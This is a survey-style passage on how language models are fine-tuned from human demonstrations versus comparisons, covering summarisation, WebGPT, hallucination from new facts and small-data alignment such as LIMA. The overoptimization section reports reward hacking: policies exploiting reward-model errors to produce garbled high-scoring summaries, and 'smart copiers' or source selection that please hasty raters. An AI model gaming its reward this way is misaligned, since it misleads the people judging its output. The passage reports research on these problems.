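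The supervised model seems to have imitated the Reddit users' summaries fairly well. Labellers gave full marks to 20% of its summaries and 23% of the users', compared with 45% for the feedback-trained model. However, the users had written their summaries quickly for other Reddit users, whereas the labellers had detailed instructions, a training period and regular feedback from the researchers. The experiment therefore compares two groups of people as well as two kinds of data. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which the researchers considered too expensive.

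### The same labellers, writing and comparing

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran that test on a smaller task. Their system summarised novels by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries, and repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. The test used only passages from near the beginning of each book and a model with 6 billion parameters. The same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons.

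A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, a model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Additional demonstrations were helping less and less, while comparisons were still improving the results.

The difference is larger when measured by labeller time instead of number of labels, because labellers made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. Producing 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons took about as much time as producing 13,300 demonstrations, and the model trained on that mix beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. This is better evidence than the Reddit result, though it comes from one model size and one kind of writing.

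### Ranked tasks and pass-or-fail tasks

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, studied which tasks benefit from learning "not just what to do but also what not to do". They used nine datasets and models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each training example was a pair of responses to the same prompt, one good and one bad.

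The imitation models trained on the good response alone, with the usual loss on its tokens. The preference models, which are reward models under another name, gave each response a score and trained on both, with

loss = log(1 + e^(score of bad − score of good))

The loss is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the good response. It is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 when the good response is one point ahead, and 1.31 when it is one point behind.

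At test time, both kinds of model had to identify the better of the given responses. A preference model picked the one with the higher score, and an imitation model picked the one whose tokens had the higher average log probability. (With a sum instead of an average, long responses would tend to lose just for being long.)

In three of the datasets, responses vary in quality by degree. These datasets are the Reddit summaries, a test of which continuation of an everyday event is most sensible, and pairs of scenarios to rank by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. Preference models did far better on these, and their lead tended to grow with model size. In the other six datasets, a response is either right or wrong, as when a Python function passes or fails its tests, and the two methods performed about equally well at every size.

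The way the pairs are made probably explains much of this. If labellers rank summaries A, B and C from best to worst, the dataset may contain the pairs "A over B" and "B over C". The imitation model then trains on A and B as equally good examples, even though B lost to A, while the preference model learns to score B between A and C. On pass-or-fail tasks, no response can win one comparison and lose another, so the imitation model trains only on responses that passed. Askell and colleagues write that imitation on ranked data means either training on only the very best examples, which may be few, or imitating many worse ones.

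To compare the methods on code, Askell and colleagues took about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories, deleted the bodies, had models write replacements and ran the original tests on them. After training on these, the preference and imitation models each ranked 100 new attempts at every test function, and their top choices were correct about equally often. But the imitation models had an unusually good start, because they had already trained on 100 billion tokens of mostly Python code. In the same year, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found that on mathematics problems, a model trained to check solutions gained more from extra data than one trained to imitate them. Askell and colleagues suggest that the results differ because there were only thousands of mathematics problems but millions of Python files. If so, imitation may match preference modeling on pass-or-fail tasks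 only when the model already knows the subject very well.

### Recognising a good answer and writing one

Askell and colleagues measured how well models rank answers that already exist, not how well they write. An imitation model can be a good writer and a poor judge, since it gives a low probability to an excellent summary in unusual words. Stiennon and colleagues had already measured something similar. They took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often different ways of choosing between them agreed with a labeller:

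| Who wrote both summaries | Higher probability under the 6.7B supervised model | Higher score from the 6.7B reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 61.9% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 54.3% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B feedback-trained model | 47.3% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

Probability under the supervised model is some guide to quality when the summaries are fairly weak. For summaries by the best writer, it is no better than chance, while the reward model agrees with a labeller about as often as another labeller does. This helps to explain the preference models' large lead on ranked tasks, but their lead in writing need not be as large.

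Askell and colleagues were interested in ranking mostly because of the next step, reinforcement learning. They expected it to improve roughly in step with preference models, because a reward model has to distinguish good answers from bad ones to reward them. This is reasonable, but their experiments did not include any reinforcement learning.

### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on answers that models had researched and written. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model received a description of the current page and replied with a command to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or take some other action. After browsing, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had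 quoted.

Training could not have started with comparisons alone, because a pretrained model doesn't know the format of the browser's commands, and the browser ignores text in any other format. Two attempts by such a model would both have achieved nothing, so a judge would have had no basis for preferring one. Contractors therefore answered about 6,000 questions in a version of the browser with buttons, and software recorded their actions as commands for the model to imitate.

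The cloned models could browse, and contractors then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, mostly by models of this family. Nakano and colleagues used the resulting reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the cloned model makes n separate attempts at a question and the user gets the one with the highest reward score. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

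| Answers | Compared with | How often people preferred them |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 attempts by the cloned model | One attempt by the cloned model | 68% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | One attempt by the cloned model | 58% |
| Best of 64 attempts by the cloned model | The contractors' own answers | 56% |
| Best of 64 attempts by the cloned model | The top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |

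Selection does not alter the cloned model, so the first row means that the clone could already write better answers than it usually did, and that the reward model could identify them. Doing so took 64 times as much computation per question. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection beat reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. The reward model had also trained mainly on answers from cloned models and from selection, so it may have been less reliable on answers produced by reinforcement learning.

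The third row is the most interesting for imitation because the model is judged against the same people whose work it was trained on. Nakano and colleagues took the result as a sign that comparisons were essential, since they wouldn't expect a model that only imitated its demonstrators to beat them more than half the time. They allow that it might if it were less erratic than they were.

Some of the apparent advantage of comparisons can be an artefact of a badly trained clone. Much of the gap that Nakano and colleagues first saw between cloning and reinforcement learning closed once they tuned the cloned model's number of training epochs and the randomness of its sampling. (They tuned these partly by reward model score, so even the improved clone owed something to comparisons.)

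The two kinds of data also did not get equal effort. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of comparing. The extra hours probably would not have done as much good if the contractors had spent them on demonstrations. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the model's reward score by about 0.13 points. A 68% preference corresponds to about 0.75 points, so matching it would take nearly six doublings, or more than fifty times as many demonstrations. This estimate extrapolates the trend far beyond the measured range, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

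### When a policy exploits the reward model

One argument for demonstrations is that learning from comparisons introduces its own errors. A policy trained against a reward model built from comparisons can earn more reward by exploiting that model's mistakes. A model trained to imitate a decent writer may be mediocre, but its training doesn't reward it for misleading people.

Some of the mistakes come from the labellers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained an earlier summariser on 60,000 comparisons and got what they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article.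 WebGPT's procedure has a similar weakness because contractors judged whether an answer's references supported it, which encourages a model to pick sources that look convincing over sources that fairly represent the evidence.

Other mistakes come only from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers were not asking for advice. Their smaller reward model scored the altered summaries higher than the originals about two thirds of the time.

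To test the effect of optimizing a policy heavily against the reward model, they trained several policies with weaker and weaker restraints and had people judge the output. Summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher reward scores went with lower human ratings. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the most extreme policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Nearly all its summaries described somebody stubbornly doing something, followed by three question marks, a complaint about negative effects and a misspelt plea for help. The reward model's scores for these summaries were meaningless because its training data contained nothing like them.

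*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* calls this regime overoptimization, where a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true one.

That September 2026 paper also notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* had measured this in 2024.

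### Holding the policy near its clone

The usual protection is a KL penalty on divergence from the cloned model. Ziegler and colleagues had used it in 2019 to keep a policy within the range where its reward model was valid, and to stop it from producing only a few kinds of output. In their style experiments, labellers judged only style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

The penalty is mild. Stiennon and colleagues set its constant β to 0.05 for their main models, so making a summary a thousand times as probable as it was under the clone reduced its reward by only about 0.35 points (0.05 × ln 1,000).

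Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a policy can safely move. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large reward model play the part of the human and supply the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized policies against the smaller ones. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the cloned starting point, the true score followed these formulas:

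best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is different from the one in the penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, selection works best at d = 1.25, or choosing from about 12 attempts, and the gain falls to zero at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 attempts. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

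At any given distance from the clone, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings, but it suggests that the protection comes from staying near the clone, however that is done. Best-of-64 selection stays near it automatically, because it cannot make any answer more than 64 times as probable as before. Its divergence from the clone is about 3.2, whereas Nakano and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning on their largest model at a divergence of about 12.

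A penalty that keeps the policy close to the clone limits how much the policy can discover beyond what the clone would often do, and it helps preserve any bad behavior the clone has. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reports better results on addition problems from a penalty that is weaker wherever the original model was uncertain.

The reply is right that comparisons introduce a new kind of failure, which is worse than mediocre copying if nobody checks the output. But in these experiments, people preferred the moderately optimized models to the clones, and the garbled summaries appeared only when the researchers deliberately optimized too far.

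### Why demonstrations became the first stage

Demonstrations remained in use partly because the remedy for overoptimization requires a good clone for the policy to stay near. The policy also starts from the clone, as did the reward model in the summarising and browsing projects. Most importantly, the clone produces attempts worth comparing. WebGPT is the extreme case, because a pretrained model can't use its browser before being trained on demonstrations, but even with an ordinary question, comparing two rambling continuations reveals little.

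Once a model can make sensible attempts at a task, another demonstration mostly shows it what it can already do, and a person can often judge two attempts faster than write a third. Comparisons can also remain useful as the model changes, because people can judge each new version's answers and their new faults. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations first and then on comparisons, and labellers preferred it to a model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time.

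## When the demonstrator and the model know different things, from 2021

A contractor who isn't sure when a treaty was signed can look up the date before writing an answer. The dataset then contains the date but not the search, so a model trained on it learns to give dates without looking anything up. Later training on comparisons may penalise a wrong date, but by then the model has already learned from the demonstrations to state one confidently.

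### Confidence without the information

Leo Gao described the general problem in 2021. Demonstrators act on everything they know, including things the recording doesn't show. When an action depends on that hidden knowledge, a model trained to imitate the demonstrator can only match them on average.

Suppose customers write to a chain of shops to ask when their branch closes. Seven branches in ten close at 6 and the rest at 8. The messages don't name the branch, but the demonstrator happens to know which one each customer uses, and always gives the right time. A perfect clone answers "6 o'clock" 70% of the time and "8 o'clock" 30% of the time, as flatly as the demonstrator did. If h stands for the hidden information, the clone's probabilities are

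P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h)

This is the same as picking a branch at random, in proportion to how common it is, and then answering as if the customer had named it. The clone is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Always saying "6 o'clock" would be wrong only 30% of the time, and asking which branch the customer meant would avoid the error. But the demonstrator never needed to ask, so the clone doesn't either. Its loss is already as low as it can go, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

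Gao's main worry was that this failure is silent. In principle, developers could put everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, but people leave a great deal unsaid. If the developers forget one fact, the model guesses and gives no sign that anything is missing.

The model can also know more than the demonstrator. The clone then asks questions it could have answered itself and ignores what it knows, so it decides as poorly as the person did. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and can make a model look less capable than it is. Differences in skill have the same effect. For example, a clone uses a calculator as often as the demonstrator did, whether its own mental arithmetic is better or worse.

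The problem also arises when the demonstrator is another model. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token that a student model writes. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that if the teacher has seen extra evidence, the student learns to be as certain as the teacher without having that evidence. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, suggests that the teacher can safely use extra information if the student can work it out from what it will have when deployed. The shop's demonstrator uses information that does not meet this condition, and is also a simple case of an expert whose behaviour the learner cannot represent.

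### A hundred questions

How much harm miscalibration (a mismatch between confidence and accuracy) does depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a demonstrator answers 100 questions correctly, and a model trained to imitate the demonstrator knows 60 of the answers and guesses the other 40. If a quarter of its guesses are right, it gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the wording doesn't show which are which.

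If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and "I don't know" earns 0, the clone scores 70 − 60 = 10. A model that answered the 60 questions it knew and abstained on the rest would score 60. Under these rules, a guess with probability p of being right raises the expected score only if p − 2(1 − p) is positive, so p must exceed two thirds. If wrong answers lost no points, as in many exams, the clone would score 70 and the abstaining model 60.

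The behavioural cloning loss rewards guessing, however harmful a wrong answer would be. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25, that answer adds −ln 0.25, or 1.39, to the loss. Moving half of this probability to "I don't know" raises the figure to −ln 0.125, or 2.08, because the demonstrator never wrote "I don't know". Training therefore makes "I don't know" less probable, even when it is the best response the model can give.

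### Guesses that become evidence

A guess in a longer output can cause further errors, because it stays in the text and influences what the model writes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analysed this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the game, without being told where the prize was, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because in the recordings the opened box always contained it. The model wrongly treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if an expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

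They also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by playing machine 3 and gets nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model treats its own move as an expert's, it counts the move as evidence that machine 3 is the best, and the probability rises to 33%. If machine 3 is the best, an expert is six times as likely to play it and it is a third as likely to pay nothing, so the odds that it is the best double.

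In one of the printed runs, the model played a bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with the error. With the error corrected, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These six short runs illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes the equivalent for language models. Once a model writes that Maxwell is the author of something, that claim becomes part of its input for the next step, just as it would if a well-informed person had written it.

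The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(action). The model learns from an action's result but not from having chosen it. In the slot-machine calculation, this removes the factor of six. A network can learn this through what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. The learner's own action stays in the history, so the network learns how little evidence that action gives about the hidden facts.

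DAgger also uses an expert's responses to situations the learner has reached, but it does so to correct errors that come from imperfect copying. A learner that could copy the expert's probabilities exactly would gain little from it, but self-delusion can persist no matter how powerful the model is or how many recordings it is trained on.

A fixed set of recordings generally isn't enough to correct the error. If the learner opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with box 1 may come from a game where the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone. They expected little harm when the model's observations reveal most of the hidden information, as a detailed prompt might. The risk is greatest when the prompt is vague and the model has no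 way to get clarification.

### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also go wrong by using information that the demonstrator ignored. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every demonstration but fails once someone moves the bowl. Pim de Haan and colleagues named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

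For a driving program, the misleading cue may be the car's own speed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes policies that learn from recordings that a stopped car stays stopped. A policy that sees its recent history can make a similar mistake by repeating its previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem (unrelated to Christiano's copycat agent). If a driver waits at a red light for 300 video frames and then pulls away, a program that always repeats the last action agrees with the driver in 299 of them but never pulls away.

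De Haan and colleagues proposed training policies on many guesses about which inputs matter, then choosing among them by trying them out or asking the expert. They tested this only in fairly simple, artificial settings. The 2026 robotics paper finds that later fixes have mostly worked on one version of the problem at a time. It notes that some researchers blame distribution shift instead of confusion about causes. The two explanations overlap, since relying on a wrong cue does no harm until the situation changes.

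### Schulman's argument about unknown facts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument about missing knowledge to chatbots in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he compared fine-tuning to learning how to use a store of facts the model already has. If the model knows that Star Wars is science fiction, a demonstration with that answer teaches it to report what it knows. If it has never encountered the name of the film about Han Solo, a demonstration with the answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing. Demonstrations of "I don't know" can also teach a model to withhold facts it has.

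Goldberg (2023) set out this argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The argument applies to questions the model must answer from memory, not to tasks such as summarising a text in the prompt. Memorising the one new answer would be harmless, but a model that generalised from it would learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it knew one.

A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT's demonstration-trained model had made up less than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. A more basic problem with the objection is that the InstructGPT result was for tasks whose answers should come entirely from the prompt, which Goldberg's argument doesn't cover. A third reader asked why fine-tuning all the parameters wouldn't simply add the new fact to the model's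 stored knowledge, a better objection that took an experiment to answer.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used Google's PaLM 2-S model and short factual questions made from Wikidata, a public database. To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most likely answer and 16 random ones each time. They sorted the facts into four groups:

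- HighlyKnown, if the most likely answer was always right (24% of facts).
- MaybeKnown, if it was sometimes right (23%).
- WeaklyKnown, if only random answers were ever right (17%).
- Unknown, if no answer was right (36%).

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of Unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learnt the Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. When they stopped training at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the Unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 epochs, when the model had learnt every training example, accuracy was lower, and the drop was larger for datasets with more Unknown facts.

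The clearest comparison comes from training on one group at a time:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on Unknown facts, the model got almost half of the questions wrong that it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning. The best facts to train on were those it could recall only unreliably, perhaps because they trained it to retrieve facts it would otherwise have missed.

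Gekhman and colleagues also found that a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learnt) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learnt)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half the facts are Unknown, learning all the known half takes accuracy to about 40.6%, and then learning the Unknown half lowers it to about 36.4%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

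The model eventually learnt the new facts but lost the use of others, which largely counters the expectation that training would simply add to what it knew. The experiment covers only one model and very short answers. It also leaves the cause of the falling accuracy uncertain, a limitation that became important later. Gekhman and colleagues took the fall as a sign that the model had learnt to answer without relying on its knowledge, but accuracy would also fall if training had damaged the knowledge itself.

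### Invented answers or damaged memory

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, have the best evidence that models learn a way of guessing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to questions unfamiliar to the model were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, the fine-tuned model favoured the right letter if the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its answers moved towards the same even split. Kang and colleagues explain this as a "blind guess". The model can't learn why each unfamiliar answer is right, but it can reduce its loss by learning which answers such questions usually have. In the same way, a model trained on detailed biographies of obscure people would learn to invent details about other obscure people.

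Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's existing knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, before the models had learnt much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learnt answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

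Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) challenge Schulman's explanation most directly, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models, and accuracy on facts the model had known fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some had names like those of real towns, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes as names. If the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have caused it, since the model knew neither. With a million new facts, the town-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4.

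With 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for names mixed with parts of codes, and 10.3 for fully town-like names. Kaplan and colleagues attribute these differences to overlap in the model's internal representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly.

This is strong evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Schulman's explanation. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. This measure leaves out questions whose answers the model never knew, which were Schulman and Gao's main concern. The two explanations may well account for different errors.

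Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing Schulman's claim on ordinary demonstrations. They divided crowd-written answers into separate claims and checked which ones Qwen 3 4B could recall. They then built training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, 302, but with different claims in the other 1,777 answers. Each trained model wrote biographies of 500 people:

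| Factual claims in training that the model already knew | Claims in its biographies that Wikipedia supported | Biographies it refused to write |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.8% | 214 |
| Half | 39.5% | 13 |
| None | 39.1% | 4 |

The model learned to decline often from the same 302 refusals only if its other training answers contained nothing it didn't know. This fits the view that demonstrations of unknown facts teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The result needs repeating because the answers also differed somewhat in length and the test used only one model.

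### "I don't know", matched to the model

If a model learns what to guess from the training answers to unfamiliar questions, developers can change those answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown and replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model that answered every question got 43.0% right. Longer training also stopped lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered.

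Out of every 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22. Under the scoring rule above, the total rose from −71 to about −9, but more than a third of the answers the model gave were still wrong.

The "I don't know" labels have to match what the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues trained one model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and another to give that answer to the same number of questions chosen at random. The first model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The second abstained about equally often whether it knew the answer or not. In the hundred-question example, a model that abstains on 40 questions at random answers 36 it knows and 24 it doesn't. It gets 42 right and 18 wrong and scores 6, which is worse than the clone that never abstains.

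Human writers can't supply the right labels on their own, because those labels depend on what the model knows. If a writer honestly answers "I don't know", the model may learn to withhold something it could have answered. Writers can't easily guess what the model has learnt, and labels that suit one model might be wrong for the next. Someone has to test the model itself, which Gekhman and colleagues did by running PaLM 2-S 170 times for each fact, or more than 15 million times in total.

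Becker and colleagues did something similar for long answers. Another model wrote five questions about each claim, and they kept the claim if at least two of the questions drew the right answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. About a fifth of the factual claims in the crowd-written answers failed this test, and another model rewrote the answers without them. After training on the rewritten answers, 56% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 36% after training on the originals. But part of this improvement came from caution, since the model refused 252 of the 500 requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims roughly halved.

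Simply having the model write its own training answers did not help in their tests, since it can invent facts in those too.

Other methods are meant to preserve what the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself, much as RLHF keeps a policy close to the behaviour-cloned model it started from. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2 while still letting the model learn new ones, but it doesn't teach the model when to abstain.

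Schulman thought that demonstrations could show a model how to express doubt, but that it needed reinforcement learning to learn when to do so. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a reward like the one in the example, with 1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Their models abstained more on less familiar questions when abstaining scored 0, but guessed when it scored −3, the same as a wrong answer.

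Goldberg points out that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so some demonstrations may still have to come first. Becker and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3, a model with public checkpoints, are consistent with demonstrations introducing such answers and later training making them more common. The model refused to write 9 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after training on comparisons and 229 after reinforcement learning, while the supported share of its claims rose from 31% to 52%.

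The problem remains unsolved. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models trained to abstain may refuse too much or still make things up. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that current models are generally poor at abstaining, that the skill transfers badly to new subjects, and that further fine-tuning can weaken it.

### Copying people's mistakes

Even a model that always abstained when it didn't know something would repeat errors it had learnt as facts. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 and found that larger models were generally less truthful, presumably because they had learnt popular myths better. That year, OpenAI researchers found a similar effect in Codex, a model trained on public code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and the gap grew with model size.

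This is a reasonable prediction, because someone who has already written several bugs will probably write more. But self-delusion could do harm here. If the model introduces a bug itself, the bug becomes part of the text, and the model may continue as a careless programmer would.

Matching demonstrations to the model's knowledge doesn't remove errors that the writer and the model share. Becker and colleagues' filter checks whether the model can recall a claim, not whether it is true, so a myth that the writer believes and the model has learned would pass. Their rewritten answers improved the biographies by 20 points but raised the TruthfulQA score only from 54.4% to 55.5%.

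## What a limited set of demonstrations teaches, 2023 to 2026

Users make far more kinds of request than any set of demonstrations can include, but models often handle the unfamiliar ones. Training GPT-3 on eighty answers changed how it responded to questions unlike any in that set, and InstructGPT followed instructions in languages that were rare in its training data. In such cases the model must be extending some rule it learned from the examples, which may not be the rule the developers intended. From 2023, researchers tested how little data a model needs, what it learns from that data, and how it responds to requests the data doesn't cover.

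### A thousand chosen examples

In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 demonstrations, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from a public collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

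"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" aimed for varied prompts and answers in a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, it took only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, excluding any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. Many of the answers written specifically for the dataset acknowledged the question before answering it. The dataset totaled about 750,000 tokens.

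Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models:

| LIMA compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

LIMA also did better than Alpaca, a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The table counts ties in LIMA's favour, so workers strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The result against text-davinci-003 is striking because OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning, but the two models also started from different pretrained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method.

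Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

Their best evidence comes from tests of conversation. Each of the 1,000 examples contained a single question and answer, and LIMA failed to follow a request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. The researchers then added 30 example dialogues and trained the model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the ability probably came from pretraining, though the model didn't use it reliably until the demonstrations included some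 conversation.

Tests on a smaller LLaMA model suggested which properties of the data matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average score by half a point, while using up to sixteen times as many examples made no clear difference. Training on Stack Exchange also led to better scores than training on wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of Stack Exchange prompts, though they acknowledge that the two sites may differ in other ways.

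LIMA was weakest where it had few demonstrations. Only 13 of the 1,000 showed a refusal of all or part of a harmful request. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model responded safely to 80%, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit.

### Copies of ChatGPT

Under the hypothesis, fine-tuning mostly teaches style. People who compare two answers may also be judging mostly style, so a good result in such a comparison is weak evidence that a model is knowledgeable. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested style and knowledge separately in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

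In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material, about 200 times the size of LIMA's dataset.

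Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Results on factual tests were less favorable. The researchers also trained copies on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the format of Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with short answers from Wikipedia.

| Training data | Natural Questions score, 7B model | Natural Questions score, 13B model |
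|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

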